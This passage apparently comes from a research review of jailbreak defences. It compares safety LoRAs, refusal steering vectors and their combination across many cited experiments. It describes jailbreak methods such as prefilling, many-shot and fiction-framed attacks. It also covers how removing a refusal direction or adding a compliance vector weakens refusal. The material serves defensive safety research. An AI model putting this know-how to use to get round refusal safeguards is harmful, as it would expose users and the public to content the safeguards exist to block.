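The matrices W_g and W_u expand the activation into two longer lists. The block applies a nonlinear function φ to the first list, multiplies the two entry by entry, and uses the down-projection W_d to shrink the result to its original size. If the changes are small enough to ignore their squares and products, an activation edit before the block changes the output by:

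W_d[p ⊙ (W_gΔh) + q ⊙ (W_uΔh)]

A weight change alters it by:

W_d[p ⊙ ((ΔW_g)h) + q ⊙ ((ΔW_u)h)] + (ΔW_d)m

p and q depend only on the original model and the prompt. The two formulas have the same form except for the last term, (ΔW_d)m, which comes from changing the down-projection. An activation edit placed after the block can add this term directly.

When the LoRA has rank 1, its update to W_d is a column b times a row a, so the extra term equals (a·m)b. This is a steering vector b whose strength, a·m, depends on the prompt, much like AlphaSteer's edit.

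In a Llama 3.2 model, the feed-forward block accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's output. The rest came from attention and the skip connection, which carries the incoming activation forward unchanged. Adila and colleagues therefore edit the output of the whole layer, as Hill does. With rank-8 edits at every layer, their models scored on average 0.2 to 0.9 points below full fine-tuning on six reasoning and question-answering tasks, while training at most 0.04% of the parameters. ReFT, also applied at every layer, scored 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning. A well-placed activation edit can therefore come close to the accuracy of weight training, at least on tasks with a single right answer.

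### What only the combination can express

The remaining difference comes from the skip connection. In a two-dimensional example from Adila and colleagues, a layer adds F(x) = max(0, x) to its input, a number x. Both x and F(x) lie on the first axis, so the layer outputs (x + F(x), 0).

- Changing the weights that follow F can rescale F(x) or send part of it to the second axis. It gives (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)), so the x term stays as it was.
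- An activation edit after the layer receives only the sum. It gives (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))), so it can't treat x and F(x) differently.
- Using both can produce any combination γ₁x + γ₂F(x) on the first axis.

Suppose a model computes x + F(x) and the task is to output the absolute value of x, which equals −x + 2F(x). Weight training alone can't do this, because F(−2) is 0 and the output for x = −2 stays at −2. An activation edit alone would have to multiply the sum by −1 to correct the output for x = −2, but it would then turn the sum for x = 2, which is 4, into −4. Together they can do it, because the weight change turns x + F(x) into x − 2F(x) and the activation edit multiplies the result by −1.

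Training one part after the other can miss this solution. If a developer first trains the weights alone to reduce the squared error, the weights learn to cancel F(x), which makes the output correct for every positive x. The layer then outputs x, and an edit that can only rescale x can't turn it into its absolute value. So even if both parts together are more expressive, Hill's sequence of LoRA and then ReFT may not find what they could express.

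The example also holds F fixed and considers a single layer. LoRA often changes the weights inside the feed-forward block too, and later layers can compensate for what one layer can't do. In a real model, x and F(x) may also point in different directions, which would let an activation edit partly separate them, though the edit might need very large coefficients.

### Training both parts together

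When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and an activation edit at the same time, both learned to change the layer's output along the same directions, because both reduce the same error. Let R hold the remaining errors on the training examples, Y the layer's outputs and F the features inside it. Early in training, the activation edit grows in proportion to RYᵀ and the weight update in proportion to RFᵀ. R appears in both, so the errors determine which output directions either can use. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the 50 strongest directions of the two updates matched almost one to one.

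To prevent this, Adila and colleagues remove from the activation edit every output direction that the LoRA uses. They replace W₂, the matrix that produces the edit, with (I − VVᵀ)W₂, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the LoRA's output directions. For example, if the LoRA's only output direction is (1, 0), an edit of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

The table shows accuracy in percent. The activation edit has rank 64, which gives it nearly as many parameters as the rank-8 LoRA. The combined methods use both the edit and the LoRA.

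| Model | Task | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 | Activation edit | Both, no constraint | Both, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 31.8 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BoolQ | 84.7 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | WinoGrande | 57.0 | 64.3 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GSM8K | 22.6 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BoolQ | 84.7 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
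| Gemma-3-1B | WinoGrande | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 37.6 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | BoolQ | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | WinoGrande | 84.6 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.5 |

Adila and colleagues report gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone. That figure matches BoolQ on Llama-3.2-1B, where accuracy rose from 84.7% with the rank-8 LoRA to 88.5% with the combination. The activation edit alone reached 86.2%, and a rank-16 LoRA reached 88.4% with slightly more parameters than the combination. Across all nine rows, the constrained combination beat the rank-16 LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times, including one loss of five points. A developer could get most of the benefit by making the LoRA larger.

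None of these tasks involved jailbreaks or harmful requests, and the constraint could make a safety patch less effective. A safety LoRA may well write along the refusal direction. If so, a patch barred from using the LoRA's directions could not push along the refusal direction at that layer, even if blocking the jailbreak required a stronger push.

### Turning a LoRA into a steering vector

Because the two kinds of change are similar, a developer can try to convert one into the other. The most direct way is to run the same prompts through the model with and without the LoRA and take the difference in activations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds its vectors this way and adds them to the original model.

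Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, calculate how the activations begin to change as the LoRA is turned on:

1. They multiply the LoRA update by a strength s, so the weights become W + sΔW.
2. For each prompt, they compute how fast the activation at a chosen layer changes as s increases from zero.
3. They average these rates over many prompts to get a steering vector v.
4. They run the original model and add sv to its activations.

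The conversion has two sources of error. The first is curvature, because activations don't change linearly with the strength s. If one number in the activation equals 5 + 2s + 0.5s², the linear estimate is 5 + 2s. This gives 7 instead of 7.5 at s = 1 and 9 instead of 11 at s = 2, so doubling the strength quadruples the error. The second is averaging, because a fixed vector can't reproduce an effect that differs between prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors in terms of second derivatives, and add trained corrections to the LoRAs to keep those derivatives small.

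The experiment used rank-8 LoRAs for three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on three models and tested every combination of styles. A classifier judged how often the answers showed the requested style. With vectors at a single layer, the average was 42.6% for ordinary LoRAs and 46.4% with the corrections, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method. Most of this lead came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where it was 39.3 points, compared with 3.3 on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B.

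The LoRAs themselves did much better, reaching 78.2% when merged into the weights by simple addition. This comparison exaggerates the loss from converting LoRAs to vectors, because the merged LoRAs acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. The loss also depended strongly on the behavior. The vectors from ordinary LoRAs kept about two-thirds of the score for bullet points (63.5% against 94.3%) but little more than a quarter for analogies (20.2% against 74.2%). Kunda and colleagues did not test refusal.

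#### LoRAs that already act as steering vectors

Some LoRAs need little conversion. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks that led to broader changes. In one task, the model was trained to consistently choose either the safe option or the risky one in made-up scenarios. They then tested whether it described itself as cautious or risk-taking.

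Researchers put a rank-64 LoRA on the down-projection of one layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The LoRA could write along 64 directions, but the cosines between these vectors were almost all close to 1 or −1, so it wrote along nearly a single direction. A fixed vector extracted from the LoRA also produced the broader behavior, though less reliably. When the task was to learn a numerical function, the fixed vector matched the LoRA in early layers but varied more and generalized less well.

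A fixed vector can affect different prompts differently. In another task, the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared. With a trained vector added to the last token of every prompt, the model did this almost perfectly on new examples of the training task, probably because the vector changed how later attention layers responded to the trigger. A patch that adds the same vector to every prompt can therefore be more selective than the arithmetic at a single layer suggests.

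How much of a LoRA's effect a steering vector can reproduce depends on what the LoRA learned. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that, on three image and video models, a LoRA had no detectable advantage over steering vectors of the same size at reproducing the gains from reinforcement learning. When supervised training taught a model to draw a new person, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. Refusal may be closer to the reinforcement learning case, since chat models can already refuse, but this is a guess based on results from a very different kind of model.

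Training can also turn a steering vector into a weight update. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained models on the outputs of a steered model, and the trained models' activations moved along the steering vector. The steered behavior carried over more strongly with a rank-8 LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

If a safety LoRA acts mainly as a refusal vector, adding another refusal vector would have roughly the same effect as strengthening the LoRA. When Kasliwal and colleagues strengthened a similar weight change, refusals of harmless prompts rose steeply. A second stage is more likely to add something new if its edit depends on the prompt in a way the LoRA's doesn't. LoReFT edits and gated patches can do this.

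### Whether an old patch survives the LoRA

A developer might already have a patch when they decide to train a safety LoRA. Suppose training rotates the refusal direction by an angle θ. A patch that pushes activations by k along the old direction then moves them k cos θ along the new one and k sin θ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part may affect something else.

| Angle | Push along the new direction | Push sideways | Strength needed to restore the full push |
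|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00k | 0 | 1.00k |
| 30° | 0.87k | 0.50k | 1.15k |
| 60° | 0.50k | 0.87k | 2.00k |

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a push of size 2.0 raised a jailbreak's refusal score from 2.0 to 4.0, just enough for the model to refuse. Suppose the refusal direction then turns, and the jailbreak still scores 2.0 along the new direction. The old patch raises the score to only 3.73 after a 30-degree turn and 3.0 after a 60-degree turn, so the model doesn't refuse in either case. Doubling the patch's strength would restore the full 2.0 increase at 60 degrees, but it would also push the activation 3.46 perpendicular to the new direction.

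Part of any measured rotation of the refusal direction is noise. *RAS* (2026) computed refusal directions for the same Llama model from five sets of prompts and found an average cosine of 0.939 between them, or an angle of about 20 degrees. A developer who wants to measure the effect of training should therefore use the same prompts before and after.

Besides rotating the refusal direction, a LoRA can move a jailbreak's activations closer to refusal or further from it, which changes how strong a patch it needs, and can change how later layers respond to the patch. If the LoRA modifies only layers after the patched one, the activations at the patched layer stay the same for any given prompt. A refusal direction computed there from harmful and harmless prompts would not change, but the patch could still have a different effect.

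#### Vectors that carried over

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign that steering vectors can survive LoRA training. They trained vectors on Llama-2-7B-chat to change its persona, for example to make it seek power or wealth. The vectors still worked on a version that other developers had fine-tuned with LoRA on Chinese instructions, even when the questions were in Chinese. But that fine-tuning taught the model a language rather than refusal, so there was no particular reason to expect it to disturb the directions the vectors used.

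Other vectors lose part of their effect when moved to a related model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve maths on an instruction-tuned or maths-tuned model, then applied them to the related base model. They produced 28% to 74% of the gain that the base model got from its own vectors.

Adding the same vector to a model's activations can have a larger effect after a LoRA update. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained rank-32 LoRAs to make models report when someone had added a vector to their activations. In a safety test on Qwen2.5-32B, they used a vector from the original model that pushes towards compliance with harmful requests. At the highest strength, it raised compliance from 1% to 19% in the original model and from 23% to 55% in the LoRA-tuned one.

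The old vector's effect grew from 18 points to 32. The LoRA had weakened refusal even without steering, so more requests may have been close to the point where the model would comply. A safety LoRA should instead move requests towards refusal. A refusal patch calibrated before that LoRA was applied could then be stronger than necessary, and make the model refuse harmless requests that the LoRA had already moved closer to refusal.

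In a separate test on factual questions, Fonseca Rivera and Africa extracted new vectors for the original and LoRA-tuned versions of five models. Steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4.3 to 25.4 points more often in the tuned versions, partly because strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, while the tuned ones stayed fluent. The test did not cover reusing vectors extracted before tuning, but it shows that vectors extracted after tuning need a new steering strength too.

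#### How safety training changes refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, provide more direct evidence that safety training rotates the refusal direction. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on safe answers, on safe answers preceded by reasoning, and with ORPO, a form of preference training. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. Training with reasoning gave the most distinct direction.

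In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the directions from plain safe answers and ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72, or from about 37 to 44 degrees. A vector from one model would have 72% to 80% of its length along the other model's direction. A safety LoRA may change a chat model less than these figures suggest, because Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used full fine-tuning and started from base models. Those base models answered many harmful requests, whereas a chat model already has a well-developed refusal direction.

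*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, partly to how the refusals in the training data begin. If they all start with the same token, each example pushes the final activation towards the vector for that token, which concentrates refusal along few directions. More varied openings spread refusal across more directions, which makes it harder to disable by removing a single one. By the same logic, a safety LoRA trained on varied refusals may give a single steering vector less control, though Labunets tested removing the direction, not adding it.

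#### Latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of an old refusal direction on a newly trained model. It compares Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions that have extra safety adapters. One adapter was trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbed the activations at the fourth layer, and the other with embedding adversarial training, which perturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens.

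LAT made a second direction much more important to how the model represents refusal. In the original model, the strongest direction explained 49% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, and the second explained 5%. With LAT, they explained 54% and 20%, so a patch along only the strongest direction would miss the second.

Abbas and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from each model's activations and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. A lower refusal rate means the direction captured more of what the model relied on to refuse.

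| Model | Original model's direction removed | Own direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 20.38% | 20.38% | 10.77% |
| With embedding adversarial training | 24.04% | 38.08% | 13.65% |
| With LAT | 25.77% | 16.92% | 16.92% |

The original direction remained effective on both retrained models. On the LAT model, a newly extracted direction captured more of refusal than the old one, as expected. On the model with embedding adversarial training, the old direction worked better than the new one, and the LAT model's direction worked best. A direction extracted from a model is therefore not always the best one for that model, perhaps because the averages also pick up differences unrelated to refusal.

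### Order and re-extraction

None of these experiments built a refusal patch before safety LoRA training and then tested it on the fine-tuned model. But the evidence favors training the LoRA first. A developer can then see which jailbreaks still work and build the patch from the fine-tuned model's activations.

Re-extracting a steering vector takes little compute. Given what happened after embedding adversarial training, the developer should still try the old vector alongside the new one and retune the strength for each. The developer should then choose between them by measuring attack success and over-refusal on prompts not used to build either vector. A high cosine similarity between the two vectors does not make this test unnecessary, because the LoRA may have changed the strength the patch needs or the layers that follow it.

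A trained edit such as LoReFT needs the same test and, if it fails, must be retrained on the finished model. The test must be repeated after any later change to the weights. If a gate can switch the LoRA off or run it at partial strength, as in CLEAR, the patch will act on different activations at each setting, so the developer has to test it across the range the gate uses.

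## Experiments that combine weight training and steering against jailbreaks

The closest direct test of Hill's proposal predates it. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov et al., June 2024) measured how well a safety LoRA and a steering vector stop jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-chat, separately and together. This is early work, and Meta had already trained the model extensively to be harmless.

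### How KL-then-steer works

Stickland and colleagues wanted a defence that a developer could add quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak in a released model. Their steering vector is the average activation on good answers to harmful requests minus the average on bad answers. They added it at every token in layers 2 to 22. A vector strong enough to stop many attacks also made the model's ordinary answers worse.

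Their method, KL-then-steer (KTS), first trains the model to tolerate such vectors:

1. Take ordinary requests from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations.
2. Pick a random steering vector, built from the contrast between a troubling concept, such as crime, and a neutral one, such as tennis. Multiply it by a random strength, positive or negative. In one batch out of eight, use no vector.
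3. Run the model being trained with the vector, and the original model without it, and compare their next-token probabilities.
4. Adjust a rank-128 LoRA to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln[P(t)/Q(t)]

P(t) is the probability that the steered model gives to token t, and Q(t) is the original model's. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the steered model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.51.

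Steering still affected jailbreaks after this training, though the training could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. The effect probably remained because the model had trained on ordinary requests, which look different from jailbreaks. The KTS LoRA therefore prepares the model for a patch without teaching it to refuse.

Stickland and colleagues trained a separate safety LoRA, also of rank 128, to make the model refuse harmful requests. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 768 examples. Half were harmful requests, each with a good and a bad answer, and the other half were ordinary requests, with GPT-4's answers preferred to Llama's own. Training took about 50 minutes, compared with 12 hours for KTS. The researchers combined the two LoRAs by adding both updates to the original weights, with no further training.

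### What each part contributed

The main test mixed plain requests with requests placed in ten jailbreak templates. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as a successful attack. The judge's instructions classify nonsense as harmless, so a vector that garbles answers would also lower the ASR. The MT-Bench score helps reveal this damage.

A second test, with only 50 requests, used a stronger attack called prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer. The table omits the minus signs from the paper's steering strengths.

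| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak ASR | Prefilling ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Safety LoRA | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Safety LoRA | 0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| KTS | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
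| KTS | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| KTS and safety LoRA | 0 | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| KTS and safety LoRA | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

The safety LoRA lowered the jailbreak ASR by 6.0 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.10 points. Adding steering lowered the ASR by another 0.9 points and the MT-Bench score by another 0.26, so steering accounted for about an eighth of the total ASR reduction and most of the MT-Bench loss.

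Even the 0.9-point difference may be noise. If the test paired every template with every eligible request, it had about 900 to 1,800 prompts, and the standard error of the difference would be 1.2 to 1.7 points. On prefilling attacks, the ASR rose from 78% to 80% when steering was added to the safety LoRA, but this is a difference of one request out of 50.

KTS worked as intended on ordinary conversation. With steering at a strength of 0.5, the KTS model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.05 for the original model. But merging KTS with the safety LoRA raised the jailbreak ASR from 14.3% to 16.2%. Steering then lowered it to 13.5%, but 1.9 points of that 2.7-point drop only offset the increase from the merge. Compared with the safety LoRA alone, the full combination had an ASR 0.8 points lower and an MT-Bench score 0.13 points lower.

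#### A better result with a rank-1 LoRA

Stickland and colleagues also trained a rank-1 safety LoRA, and here steering helped much more.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak ASR | Prefilling ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 safety LoRA | 0 | 12.9% | 76% | 6.20 |
| Rank-1 safety LoRA | 0.125 | 7.7% | 72% | 6.01 |
| KTS and rank-1 safety LoRA | 0 | 13.8% | 80% | 6.31 |
| KTS and rank-1 safety LoRA | 0.125 | 10.6% | 72% | 6.10 |

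Without KTS, the vector stopped two-fifths of the jailbreaks that still worked after the rank-1 LoRA. This is the paper's best evidence for Hill's idea. The 5.2-point drop is several times its standard error, but the real uncertainty is larger because prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together.

A simple calculation shows how unusual the result is. Let A₀ be the ASR with no defence, A_L the ASR with the LoRA alone and A_P the ASR with the patch alone. If the two defences stop attacks independently, the ASR with both should be:

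A_L × A_P / A₀

Steering the original model at a strength of 0.25, the weakest tested, gave an ASR of 19.5%. With this value, the formula predicts 13.7% for the rank-128 LoRA with steering, close to the observed 13.4%. For the rank-1 LoRA with steering, the observed ASR was 7.7%, far below the predicted 12.4%, even though the vector on the LoRA models was only half as strong.

It is unclear why the vector helped the rank-1 model so much more. Raising the strength above 0.125 did not lower the ASR further on any of the LoRA models, and Stickland and colleagues suggest this is because the vector and the safety LoRA came from similar data. That overlap can't explain the difference between the models, because both LoRAs used the same data. The rank-1 LoRA also changed more of the weight matrices in each layer and trained at twice the learning rate, so the difference may not be due to rank. The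 rank-1 LoRA may have left more jailbreaks just short of refusal, where weak steering is enough to make the model refuse. Greater over-refusal could also explain part of the drop in ASR, and MT-Bench contains few questions that would reveal it.

#### The 44% reduction

The paper reports that its best method, KTS combined with the safety LoRA, prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while reducing helpfulness, as measured by MT-Bench, by 1.5%.

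No row in the tables of the June 2024 version shows both a 44% cut in ASR, from 20.3% to 11.4%, and a 1.5% loss on MT-Bench, to a score of 6.43. The rank-128 combination with KTS cuts the ASR by about a third, to 13.5%, and loses 3.5% on MT-Bench. The rank-1 combination cuts the ASR by 48% but loses 6.6%. The two models that score 6.43 are the safety LoRA without steering, which cuts the ASR by 30%, and the steered KTS model without the safety LoRA, which cuts it by 13%.

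#### Adding a gate

Stickland and colleagues tried two ways to apply the vector only to suspicious prompts. One used a logistic probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at layer 20. The other used Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model. The probe flagged 20% of the harmless MT-Bench questions, and Llama Guard flagged none. On the jailbreak test, the probe flagged only 67% of prompts and Llama Guard only 70%, partly because some of those requests are not clearly harmful.

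Both gates protected ordinary answers but lost much of the safety gain. Without a gate, steering at 0.5 lowered the KTS model's ASR from 20.4% to 17.7%. The ASR was 19.6% with the probe and 19.2% with Llama Guard. MT-Bench rose from 6.43 without a gate to 6.59 with the probe and 6.63 with Llama Guard. The gates evidently failed to flag many of the jailbreaks that steering could have stopped.

The probe is also harder to deploy than the experiment suggests, because it reads layer 20 while the steering vector acts from layer 2 onwards. The researchers avoided this problem by running the model both with and without steering and keeping one of the two answers for each prompt. A deployed system would have to process flagged prompts twice, or leave the earlier layers unsteered while it reads the prompt.

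The experiment did not test the gates with the safety LoRA, so it never combined all three parts of Hill's design: a safety LoRA, a patch and a gate. CLEAR later added a gated second stage to a safety-trained model, but that stage was another LoRA instead of a patch.

#### Using the same model for another patch

Llama with KTS training also worked better with a vector for a different problem, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with whatever answer a user suggests. With the vector at a strength of 1, the KTS model chose the suggested answer 35% of the time and the correct one 41% of the time, compared with 41% and 37% for the original model with the same vector. One round of weight training can therefore make a model more tolerant of patches that were not used in training, which would help a developer who expects to add new ones.

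### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, April 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving, and the model continues the pattern. The paper tests weight training, steering, and the two combined as defenses against this attack in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Weight training worked very well. It updated every weight, instead of training a LoRA, on about 4,000 examples that mixed attacks followed by proper answers with ordinary conversations. With 48 bad examples in the prompt, the share of answers that a Claude model judged appropriate rose from 56% to 98% on one set of harmful questions, and from 4% to 100% on prompts designed to make the model insult the user. Over-refusal also fell.

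Ackerman and Panickssery used vectors that represented who was speaking, not refusal. They hoped that a model that could tell its own words from a user's would stop treating the examples as its own past behavior. They tried several such vectors at many layers and strengths. Some versions were too weak to stop the attack, and those that stopped it also disrupted normal learning from examples.

They then left the vectors in place during fine-tuning so the weights could adapt to them. They also trained the vectors, sometimes along with the weights and sometimes instead of them. None of this reliably beat fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning worked well enough to leave little to improve, but the vectors had also failed to help earlier in the project, when fine-tuning was weaker.

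Ackerman and Panickssery suspected that the model could not interpret the unfamiliar vectors and treated them as noise. To test this, they first trained it on puzzles that it could solve only by using the vectors, such as repeating the words marked as the assistant's. The model solved these puzzles perfectly, but the skill did not carry over to refusing many-shot attacks.

This result is evidence against assuming that a trained activation edit will improve on weight training alone. It is weaker evidence about refusal vectors, which act on a behavior the model already has. The paper gives no figures for the steering runs, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

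### Newer comparisons

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared DPO with three steering methods trained on the same number of examples from the same dataset. The results are averages over three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. DPO lowered the ASR of a persona attack from 41.1% to 2.7%. The best steering method, a trained one called flow-based steering, lowered it to 30.8%, and the other two left it above 40%. On attacks that instruct the model not to refuse, DPO lowered the ASR from 28.8% to 1.7%, and flow-based steering lowered it to 19.8%. Both DPO and flow-based steering raised over-refusal from 20.5% to about 28%.

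So few attacks succeeded after DPO that a second stage would have little room to improve the results on these tests. But flow-based steering matched or beat DPO in some tests that used the 1.5-billion-weight model and a small, carefully filtered training set. That matters for patches because a developer may have only a few examples of a new jailbreak.

Guan and colleagues also used a probe that reads activations without editing them. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions had undone much of DPO's protection, and the 14-billion-parameter model's average jailbreak ASR had reached 50.0%. The probe lowered it to 4.2% by blocking answers it flagged as harmful, with a small increase in over-refusal. This second layer clearly added to the protection from weight training, but it did not change how the model wrote its answers.

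#### Steering after three kinds of safety training

Nguyen and colleagues trained base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen for safety in three ways, then steered the trained models towards refusal. The table shows four of their results on 250 WildJailbreak attacks and 200 MMLU questions. In each case, they added the steering vector at a strength of 20 in the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most. The last column shows the model's over-refusal rate on XSTest before steering.

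| Model and training | ASR, unsteered | ASR, steered | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | Over-refusal, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, safe answers | 32.8% | 5.6% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference training | 16.4% | 7.6% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, safe answers | 43.2% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning then safe answers | 36.0% | 17.2% | 43.0% | 42.5% | 0.8% |

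Steering can stop jailbreaks that survive safety training. Some gentler settings avoided the damage to Qwen. Halving the steering strength lowered the first model's ASR to 15.6% with no loss on MMLU. For the preference-trained Qwen, moving the vector to the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal lowered the ASR from 18.8% to 8.4% and reduced its MMLU score by half a point.

Other combinations failed. Preference-trained Gemma already had an ASR of 3.2%, and steering lowered it only to 2.8%. Adding the vector to Llama at a strength of 10 cut its MMLU score to zero after two of the three kinds of training and to 4% after the third. A steering method that works on one model may therefore ruin another, even when both have had the same safety training.

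The Gemma model trained with reasoning is the most promising case, because it rarely refused harmless prompts before steering and the vector halved its ASR. But Nguyen and colleagues do not report its over-refusal rate after steering. The Qwen model in the first row already refused most of XSTest's safe prompts, so pushing it further towards refusal would be a poor fix whatever its ASR. These results also come from single runs, and some baselines changed by several points when different layers were chosen for a zero-strength vector, which should have no effect.

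This experiment still does not fully compare weight training, steering and the two combined. It has no results for steering on the untrained base models, and its first stage was full fine-tuning, not LoRA.

### Training the weights towards an activation target

A developer can also use activations to guide weight training, then run the model without a patch. Circuit breakers, the 2024 method that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, are an early example. RepBend, from 2025, trains the model to increase the distance between its activations on safe and unsafe answers. Both methods merge Hill's two stages into one by permanently changing the weights to meet an objective defined on activations.

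Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, aimed this kind of training at the failures that Hill wants to patch. They collected 830 to 1,330 jailbreaks that fooled a model even though it refused the same requests in plain form. They then trained it to treat both versions alike, in two ways:

- Output training teaches the model to give the jailbroken prompt the same refusal that it gave the plain one.
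- Activation training minimises the average squared distance between the activations on the two prompts, over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained with each method separately and with both at once. The table shows average scores across two sets of attacks and across two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. The averages for the model without this training are calculated from its scores on the individual sets.

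| Training | Jailbreak ASR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output training produced nearly all of the effect, and adding activation training did not increase it. Irpan and colleagues think the output objective may have overwhelmed the activation objective, which had a very small weight. Adila and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a LoRA and an activation edit together, and had to force the two to differ. Training in sequence, as Hill suggests, might avoid this problem, but this experiment did not try it.

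Activation training did better on some other models. On Gemma 2 27B, it lowered the ASR on one test from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered at least as many harmless prompts as before. Output training lowered the ASR to 3.5% but made the model slightly less willing to answer. On Gemma 3 27B, activation training lowered the ASR only from 76.4% to 56.3%.

A preliminary test suggests that editing activations at a single layer may not be enough. Irpan and colleagues took prompts in which a user suggested an answer and overwrote the activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. Doing this at every layer of Gemma 2 2B raised the rate at which the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%, while doing it at one middle layer raised the rate to only 65%. The test concerned sycophancy, but information about a jailbreak could bypass a single edited layer in the same way.

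#### Repairing one jailbreak

In a small experiment posted to a forum in 2026, a researcher used activation matching to defend Qwen 2.5 1.5B against a single jailbreak, which presents a harmful request as research for a work of fiction. The researcher trained a LoRA to bring the model's layer 18 activations on the disguised request closer to those on the plain request. A second term in the loss penalised any change in the model's answers to plain requests. Without this term, the model gave bizarre answers about an unrelated coding exercise.

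On 50 requests held out from training, the refusal rate for the disguised version rose from about 20% to just under 90%. Refusals also rose for a second fiction-based disguise not used in training. The refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts did not increase, but it was already very high, at 58%. Ordinary LoRA training on the model's own refusals stopped fewer disguised requests and raised over-refusal to 72%.

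This reverses the ranking that Irpan and colleagues found. The reason may be the penalty on changed answers, the choice of one layer, or the much smaller model. The ordinary LoRA was also trained without harmless examples, which developers would normally include. Still, both experiments suggest that matching activations affects responses to harmless requests less than training on refusals does. The forum experiment also shows that a targeted repair guided by activations can be a LoRA.

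### Steering models that are already safe

Much of the remaining evidence for layering is indirect. Researchers usually test steering defences on chat models that their makers have already trained to refuse harmful requests. AdaSteer, a typical example from Zhao and colleagues, shows that a patch can stop many jailbreaks that survive one kind of safety training.

Unlike a safety LoRA, the model makers' training pursues many goals besides refusal. It left AdaSteer's three test models open to more than half of the attacks, whereas the safety LoRA from Mou and colleagues stopped nearly all the WildJailbreak attacks on Llama. A patch that stops most of the many attacks that get past the makers' training may be much less effective against the few that remain after a safety LoRA, because those could be of a different kind.

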